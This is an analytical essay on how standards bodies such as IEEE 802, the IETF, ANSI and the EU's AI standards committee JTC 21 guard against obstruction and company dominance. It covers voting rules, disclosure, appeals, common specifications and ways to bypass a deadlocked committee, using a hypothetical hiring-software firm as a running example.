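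Requiring travel would make it more expensive for Halden to send ten people. But Halden could probably still afford to send two, while a small charity might not be able to send anyone.

IEEE 802 members also lose their voting rights if they fail to return two consecutive postal or electronic ballots, or two of the last three, and they can't use past attendance to regain them. A rule like this would have helped SC 34, the document formats subcommittee, where members who didn't vote stalled the work.

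A deliberate spoiler can avoid removal for not returning ballots by voting no every time. Abstaining doesn't usually count as returning a ballot, but IEEE 802 makes an exception for members who say they lack the technical expertise. The chair can also preserve a member's vote because of hardship or an outstanding contribution. This discretion is humane, but it lets a biased chair protect allies.

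### One vote per person or one per company?

Members of IEEE 802 working groups normally vote as individuals. They must give their own expert opinion and may not follow an employer's or client's instructions. Anyone who can't accept this must leave. The rule is almost impossible to enforce, because an engineer who sincerely agrees with her employer votes the same way as one who is obeying orders. Both sides in the ultra-wideband dispute admitted that some members had voted with their employers.

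Entity voting, which gives each organisation one vote, removes the advantage of sending more people. IEEE 802 (2018) included both entity and individual voting in a proposed revision of its policies. The best evidence for entity voting is the 802.20 group's recovery, but the group also had new officers by then, so the voting rule may not fully explain the recovery.

Under entity voting, companies can gain extra votes by acting through subsidiaries or funding small firms that appear independent. Entity voting also gives a two-person consultancy the same weight as a company with forty engineers taking part.

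The IETF sets a milder limit on company influence in the committee that nominates its leaders. It draws ten volunteers at random, and if more than two have the same affiliation, it replaces the extra ones with others from the pool. Because selection is random, companies have little to gain from lobbying over who gets a seat.

### Who has to say who pays them?

Both balance rules and entity voting depend on knowing whom each member represents. ANSI replied to a comment on a 2019 disclosure proposal that even when members take part as individual experts, "someone is paying for their participation". Under ANSI's current rules, interested parties can ask for each voting member's name, affiliation and interest category, and for the sponsors of any member who serves as an individual.

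ANSI defines a sponsor as an organisation that pays specifically for someone's participation. If Halden gave a think tank a large general grant and the think tank then sent an expert to the committee, Halden might not count as the sponsor. ANSI partly closes this gap by requiring members to disclose funding from other organisations that could affect their category.

IEEE 802 is more open during meetings. It asks participants to state their employer and affiliation every time and records affiliations in the minutes. If seven people from one company supported the same change, everyone present could see the connection.

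At JTC 21, which writes Europe's AI standards, the rules can hide the fact that several members share an employer. The European Commission cites a code of conduct that commits participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" without their consent when using information that isn't in the official minutes. Confidentiality can help experts speak freely and change their minds, but a member who notices a shared employer may have to keep quiet about it.

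Disclosure has little effect unless another rule is based on the information. For example, if each individual has one vote, seven people who disclose that they share an employer still have seven votes.

### How does the IETF deal with objections?

The IETF decides by rough consensus rather than by vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282; Resnick, 2014) explains that the group must consider and answer every technical objection but need not satisfy the objector. The chair should ask whether anyone can't live with an option, and why, rather than whether everyone likes it. If the group understands a problem someone raises and decides that fixing it isn't worth the drawbacks, the chair can declare rough consensus.

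Resnick gives two extreme examples. In the first, a hundred people support a protocol, but a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In the second, a handful of experts choose a well-known algorithm, and a colleague who prefers another recruits a hundred people, some from the company's sales and marketing department, to post messages of support. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply, so the chair can declare consensus for the experts' choice despite the hundred messages.

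This approach blocks committee packing, because recruits have no influence unless they add an argument. It also makes it harder to win by wearing people down, since Resnick says the group must deal with a serious objection even if the person who raised it has given up or disappeared. It would have required Dual EC's drafters to answer Kristian Gjøsteen's late warning on the merits.

Once the group had answered her objection to a fixed error limit, Halden's engineer could not stop its work by repeating the objection. She could delay the group more by raising a new, plausible objection each month, since it would have to consider each one.

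The outcome then depends on the chair, who may be timid, biased or short of expertise. Resnick concedes that overruling a large crowd is probably the hardest decision a chair can face. RFC 7282 is also only guidance, which Resnick wrote because IETF groups were increasingly letting majorities win without answering minorities' objections. Rough consensus does not guarantee speed either. Simcoe found that commercial rivalry slowed IETF standards between 1993 and 2003, though this was before RFC 7282 set out these principles in such detail.

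### Appeals and codes of conduct

Appeals protect members from a bad chair. At the IETF, a participant can appeal the chair's finding of consensus, and a technical error is always a valid reason. ANSI lets people with a direct interest appeal over procedure if they can prove that the decision harms them.

A spoiler can lose an appeal and still benefit from the delay. ANSI's rules require an organisation to finish hearing appeals before it makes its final submission of a standard for approval, and each month of delay is worth €2 million to Halden. The rules limit delay by requiring prompt decisions and setting deadlines for appeals against actions, though members can appeal against a failure to act at any time. Organisations may charge a reasonable fixed fee for appeals, which they must be able to waive or reduce.

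ANSI also shows how a body can hear an objection without delaying the work for long. Anyone who thinks a new project duplicates or conflicts with another American standard can force a meeting by complaining within 30 days of the project's announcement. The meeting should take place within 90 days, and the result normally isn't binding. If the organisation developing the standard tries in good faith to arrange the meeting and fails, it can carry on. The committee is usually still drafting at this stage, so it may lose no time.

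Codes of conduct can target obstruction directly. The IEEE's definition of dominance includes using influence "to hinder the progress" of a project. People can report suspected misconduct anonymously, and members who persistently violate the IEEE's principles can lose the right to vote. But a majority could use these rules against an honest critic, since repeatedly raising a serious flaw also slows the work. Removing an officer of an IEEE 802 working group takes a two-thirds vote, so a bloc with more than a third of the votes can protect a chair who favours it.

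### Should committees exclude companies with a conflict of interest?

The World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty takes a much stricter approach. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco control policies from the industry's commercial interests. In 2008, the treaty's members adopted guidelines that advise governments to meet tobacco companies only when necessary for regulation, to be open about those meetings, and to keep the industry's employees off bodies that set health policy.

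Excluding an industry from a committee stops its employees from delaying or weakening a text from inside, but the industry can still lobby, fund experts who appear independent, or work through a body the rule doesn't cover. For example, Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control applies to governments, so it doesn't by itself remove tobacco companies from ISO's committee on cigarette testing.

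The European Commission rejected a conflict-of-interest rule for JTC 21 because excluding AI providers would cost the committee "much needed technical industry expertise".

This is a good argument against copying Article 5.3. Public health policy aims to reduce smoking, which directly threatens tobacco sales, whereas the AI Act allows companies to sell high-risk systems that meet its requirements. A standard written without AI developers might also be impractical, or companies might ignore it if it were voluntary.

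The argument is weaker against milder rules. A committee could let Halden's engineer explain how its software works but not let her vote on the error limit. The Commission has a similar role, with seven officials registered to observe and advise JTC 21 without voting. Requiring experts to name their employers and clients would also let the committee keep drawing on their knowledge. The Commission objects to that requirement for a different reason, saying that someone would first have to assess how publishing such information would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

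### What does public funding buy?

The EU lets companies take part and funds four organisations so that other interests can too. The money covers the organisations' work on all European standards, not just those for AI. The European Commission gives the following yearly averages for this funding.

| Organisation | Represents | EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
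| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mainly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

The funding totals about €4.2 million a year. It pays for technical experts, policy work and informing the groups' members, and the Commission's evaluation found that it covered most of the groups' costs. The groups can draft text, object to proposals and, in two cases, lead part of the work, which makes it harder for a company to present its own view as everyone's.

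Their budgets are small for the amount of work. Halden's €1 million over two years is €500,000 a year for a single committee, more than ETUC receives for all its standards work. Money also doesn't remove every obstacle. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to documents had taken nine months. The funded groups also have no automatic right to join ISO and IEC committees, where companies can influence a text before it reaches Europe. Camille Dornier, formerly of the consumer organisation BEUC, said that taking part there too would mean doubling their resources.

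Groups such as ANEC can't vote on the draft a working group produces, so they have most influence while the working group is looking for consensus. Suppose ANEC persuades a working group to require companies to publish their error rates. If enough national bodies then vote against the draft because of that requirement, ANEC can't vote in its favor.

Giving each organisation a vote at European level would help only in close decisions. The EU might achieve more by paying consumer groups and unions to join the national committees that decide how each country votes. The funded organisations think patchy national participation reduces their influence in Europe.

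### Twelve members and a two-thirds vote

A hypothetical consortium of twelve members is voting on whether to adopt a test for age bias in hiring software. Approval requires at least two-thirds of the votes cast. Halden, a software developer, controls four members: itself, a subsidiary, a consultancy that it pays and a research institute whose director it appoints. All four vote no. Of the other eight, seven vote yes and one, a rival developer, votes no. The test gets seven votes, one short of the eight it needs, so the consortium does not adopt it.

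Neither an attendance rule nor a rule removing inactive members would change the result, because Halden's four members come to every meeting and vote. Disclosure would reveal the connection, but the vote would still be seven to five unless someone changed their mind because of it.

The effect of a one-third limit depends on how the consortium classifies its members. Halden's four are exactly a third of the twelve, which the limit allows. If the rival also counts as a producer, producers hold five seats, or 42 per cent, and the consortium has to look for new members. Adding three non-producers would bring the producers down to a third, and the test would then be approved if all three newcomers voted for it.

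| Rule | For | Against | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance, removal of inactive members or disclosure alone | 7 | 5 | 58.3% | Fails |
| One-third limit, with three new members who all vote yes | 10 | 5 | 66.7% | Passes |
| One vote per company, merging only Halden and its subsidiary | 7 | 4 | 63.6% | Fails |
| One vote per company, merging all four | 7 | 2 | 77.8% | Passes |
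| Halden's four members excluded | 7 | 1 | 87.5% | Passes |

Entity voting changes the result without recruiting anyone or driving Halden out, which matters if the consortium needs access to Halden's software. But it does not establish whether the objections are right. If the rival has found that the test wrongly marks fair software as biased, the consortium could still adopt the faulty test by seven votes to two. A chair who followed Resnick's advice would make the group answer that objection first, and would count an argument repeated by Halden's four members only once.

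Entity voting also needs a broad definition of control and enough disclosure to apply it. Halden needs three separate votes, plus the rival's, to block the test. To prevent this, the consortium must trace at least two of the other three members back to Halden, but a rule based only on share ownership would cover just the subsidiary.

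## When should a deadlocked body be bypassed?

Voting rules do little to help a committee that never finishes a draft. Someone outside the committee may then give the work to a smaller group, write the rules directly, or let the law take effect without them. Members who expect one of these outcomes will bargain differently from the start.

### What is delay worth?

Suppose Halden, the hypothetical seller of hiring software, can delay its testing standard by six months. The standard would cost it €2 million a month, and a stricter official rule €3 million.

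| If the standard is six months late | Effect on Halden |
|---|---|
| The law waits for the standard | It saves €12 million |
| The law applies on a fixed date anyway | It saves nothing and must prove compliance without the standard |
| The stricter rule takes effect after the six months | It saves €12 million, then pays an extra €1 million a month |

Under the stricter rule, the extra cost cancels the saving from delay after one year. Over five years the extra cost reaches €60 million, so even a one-in-five chance of the rule is enough to make delay pointless. If Halden thinks the chance is one in twenty, delay is still profitable. A fallback therefore does little to discourage delay if nobody expects officials to use it.

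A fallback can also tempt the other side to stall. A consumer group that prefers the stricter rule gains if the committee fails.

Since the postponement in 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties have had fixed dates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, kept its original dates when its standards ran late. In July 2026, the Commission drafted an amendment that gave the standards bodies two more months but did not change the law's dates, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide. The delay therefore left manufacturers less time to prepare. The first standard came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

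### A small drafting group for six late drafts

JTC 21, the committee writing Europe's AI standards, missed its April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026). The technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's work then intervened twice. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that on 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. This freed experts' time without taking any decision away from the people working on the late drafts.

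At their meeting of 14–16 October, the boards went much further and asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts, all already active in the committee, finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments". A member with a serious objection can normally hold up a text in the working group. Under this procedure, that member could still comment but would have much less power to stop the draft.

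The boards also allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a formal vote if the public enquiry was positive. CEN and CENELEC's rules already permitted this when no technical changes followed the enquiry, but CEN-CENELEC added that JTC 21 would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. This saves at least the eight weeks a formal vote takes, plus the time needed to revise the text. But the first version can contain a flaw the committee already knows about, and companies that follow that version could still gain a presumption of conformity once the Commission cites it.

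The leaders of several of the standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to reinstate the consensus process and said that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). CEN and CENELEC replied the same day that the decision was "exceptional" and meant to deliver the standards on time, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). They also argued that every draft would still go to a public enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders.

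The project leaders had a good case on consensus, since even the boards defended the departure from it as temporary. An enquiry is also a poor substitute for a say in the drafting, because a national body has to vote on the whole text and may accept one bad clause rather than have no standard. The boards could instead have relied on an existing rule that lets a committee decide by majority after trying and failing to reach consensus. That would have helped if members were deadlocked over finished proposals, but not if the drafts were unfinished. The project leaders also had their own authority to protect. After experts raised concerns, JTC 21's chair worked with them and the heads of the working groups on a plan to carry out the measures.

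Most of the standards missed their target of the last quarter of 2026. By 21 October, only the quality management standard had come out, and the drafting group can't be credited with it because the responsible working group had unanimously agreed on the text on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began. In early December 2026, the cybersecurity and logging standards were not due until 2027.

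Review and preparation slowed the work, as did lack of consensus. By November 2025, the cybersecurity working group had finished its discussions with the other groups and sent its draft to JTC 21's leaders and the Commission for a preview, but the public enquiry did not begin until May 2026. A faster drafting group could not have shortened those six months. The measures may still have saved time on other drafts, but nobody has published an estimate of how long those would have taken without them.

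### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act gives the Commission a stronger fallback by letting it adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. It can do so only if it has requested a harmonised standard and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, or delivered a text that falls short of the request or does too little about fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard to cite, and the Commission must expect none within a reasonable period.

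Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. A provider that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard, it must repeal the common specifications that overlap with it.

JTC 21 has missed its deadlines, but it is debatable whether its remaining standards will arrive within a "reasonable period". Several have reached public enquiry. The condition protects a committee that is making real progress, but a spoiler could also use it to keep the fallback from taking effect, by making a draft always seem a few months from completion.

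The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had no plans at that stage to use common specifications for the AI Act. Two likely reasons are that JTC 21's drafts were progressing and that officials would need expertise they may not have. In *European standardization in flux* (2026), Hennessy and Mügge observe that lawmakers delegate technical rules partly because they lack the knowledge that standards bodies have. They also warn that forceful intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation.

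The Commission also has less drastic options. Two JTC 21 members told Hennessy and Mügge that Commission officials had commented on texts that did not fit the AI Act, although the researchers treat this cautiously because they had few sources. If officials can correct a draft while the committee is writing it, they have less reason to replace the committee. However, announcing no plans to use a fallback makes the fallback less of a threat.

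Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, want the Commission to use common specifications for some subjects from the start. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes their "twin track" proposal. Standards bodies would keep work that is mainly about product compatibility or minimum health and safety protection. The Commission would preside over an open, public process for rules that attract significant political debate or on which providers' interests directly conflict with other people's. A limit on errors in Halden's hiring software would probably belong in the public process, because a strict limit protects applicants but burdens Halden.

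Under this plan, the public process would go ahead whether or not a committee had failed, so nobody could postpone it by promising a draft soon. Companies also could not avoid it by finishing early, so unlike a fallback, it would not press a slow committee to finish. Sorting subjects between the two tracks would be difficult. For example, a cybersecurity standard protects users' safety but may also limit how much a company can monitor them. Yeung and Shaw themselves call for further work on the sorting criteria, and companies would have good reason to lobby over them.

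Trade officials have more practical objections. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, says it is unclear how the Commission would draft these specifications, who would take part, and whether the process would be as open as standards work. World Trade Organization rules also require technical regulations to be based on relevant international standards, and a text written in Brussels might depart from those standards. KAN, a German workplace safety body, has been critical of common specifications since October 2024, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*.

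Copyright makes the problem worse. According to Kommerskollegium, the Commission had received no harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC texts since March 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled on public access to such standards. ISO and IEC were in litigation with the Commission. The Commission may not be able to publish common specifications freely if they reuse ISO and IEC texts, and specifications that avoid those texts may not match the rules used elsewhere.

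These are reasons to write better procedures. Kommerskollegium still accepts common specifications, but wants the Commission to reserve them for well-defined exceptions. It also reports that without a harmonised standard or a fallback, companies often have to pay for expensive outside assessments.

### The Commission's proposal of October 2026

In 2022, the Commission warned that it would consider revising the EU's standardisation law if the standards bodies did not improve their governance enough. It proposed a new law in October 2026, though by then it had other reasons, including the slow development of standards and the court ruling. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) lists the main changes.

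- Standards that the Commission requests would have clearer deadlines.
- Common specifications would remain a "targeted fallback".
- Companies could use interim texts to help show that they comply while a full standard was still in progress.
- Other standards organisations could contribute when the work was urgent or highly specialised.

The Commission estimates that these changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. JTC 21 is already close to the faster pace. Counting from the Commission's request in May 2023, its quality management standard took legal effect after three years and five months, and its logging standard will have taken four years if it appears in May 2027 as planned. The AI Act's timetable depended on the committee working much faster than European standards bodies usually do.

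Interim texts could make delay less useful to a spoiler, because the committee would still have a text while the final standard was held up. But a company that likes a mild interim text would have a new reason to prevent a stricter final one.

The proposal would also require standards bodies to publish a list of everyone who takes part in developing each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article by the Greek open-technology group ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ. Outsiders could then check who sits on committees such as JTC 21, particularly if the list gave affiliations.

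In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the plan on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology and expects open-source groups to benefit. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ supports opening the system to other standards organisations because many important software standards come from bodies without official EU status. But it warns that a separate bill, Omnibus IV, sets out a different procedure for common specifications, and it says the Commission should use these specifications only as a last resort.

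Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC support faster standards but say parts of the proposal could weaken and fragment the system. They would lose some of their exclusive role, so they are partly defending their own position. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, said in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could reduce their role in standards work to supporting EU legislation. In Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SMEunited and two other groups welcomed the aims but asked for stronger representation. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the law, so it is unlikely to help with the AI standards already in progress.

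### Going ahead without the reluctant members

Members who want a strict agreement can also leave a deadlocked body and negotiate among themselves. In the 1990s, some governments wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines, but any member of the UN's Conference on Disarmament could block a decision. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and their talks in Oslo in September 1997 allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions, did not get them, and did not sign. The other governments could refuse because the treaty did not need a US signature, and 122 countries signed it that December.

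The Mine Ban Treaty was negotiated outside a deadlocked body, but the United States, Russia and China did not join the treaty. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving because they saw a threat from Russia. Such a coalition is hard to keep together when its members feel threatened by states that never joined.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, keeps reluctant countries inside but limits their power to block decisions. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, they can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The new limits bind every party, even those that voted against them. The parties have always reached consensus, and the possibility of a vote probably helps, because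 a lone objector gains little by holding out. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

A body has to adopt a rule for deciding without consensus before a dispute makes that rule valuable. The UN climate talks failed to do this. The founders of an AI evaluation consortium could more easily write into its charter that a two-thirds majority may tighten an existing test.

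Leaving out reluctant companies is easiest with a voluntary commitment, but a strict promise by a few can achieve less than a mild one by everybody. Suppose a strict standard for hiring software would prevent 60 per cent of unfair rejections and a mild one 20 per cent. If everyone would accept the mild standard, a coalition using the strict one does better only if its members screen more than a third of all applicants. If they screened a quarter, the coalition would prevent 15 per cent of all unfair rejections. It might still be worthwhile if its example persuaded others to join later.

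### Can companies capture the fast track?

Bypassing a committee moves the decisions to fewer people, so a company that influences one or two of them gains more. Companies employed 38 per cent of the JTC 21 members on Corporate Europe Observatory's list. Company employees would form a majority in about 28 per cent of groups of five chosen at random from that list, but in only about 3 per cent of groups of 50. A drafting group isn't chosen at random, so its balance depends even more on who selects it.

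A standards organisation may be easier to capture than the deadlocked one it replaces. According to Hennessy and Mügge, the European Commission complained in 2022 that some multinationals had acquired more votes in ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, than the organisations representing all stakeholders.

Putting the Commission in charge does not remove companies' influence either. AI companies had separate workshops during the drafting of the EU Code of Practice. But campaigners could compare the Code's successive drafts, which they can't do with JTC 21's. A public process makes companies' influence easier to detect, even if it doesn't reduce it.

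A bypass is most likely to help when a committee has workable options but its members can't agree on one, as in the ultra-wideband dispute, where an outsider could have chosen either design. When nobody knows how to measure what the law requires, such as fairness in hiring, a smaller group won't know either and will have fewer experts. JTC 21 seems to have had some of both problems, along with slow reviews, which may be why a new drafting group did not solve its delays.

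Officials can also justify a bypass without proving that somebody is spoiling. A deadline set in advance applies equally to a stalling company, a divided committee and a campaign group that would rather have no standard. Officials can start preparing the fallback before that date, so that the threat is believable and they don't have to write a complicated text in a hurry. They can also publish their drafts and explain how they dealt with technical objections, including those from the companies they bypassed. Under Article 41's repeal rule, the committee can still replace the Commission's text by finishing a standard that the Commission can cite.
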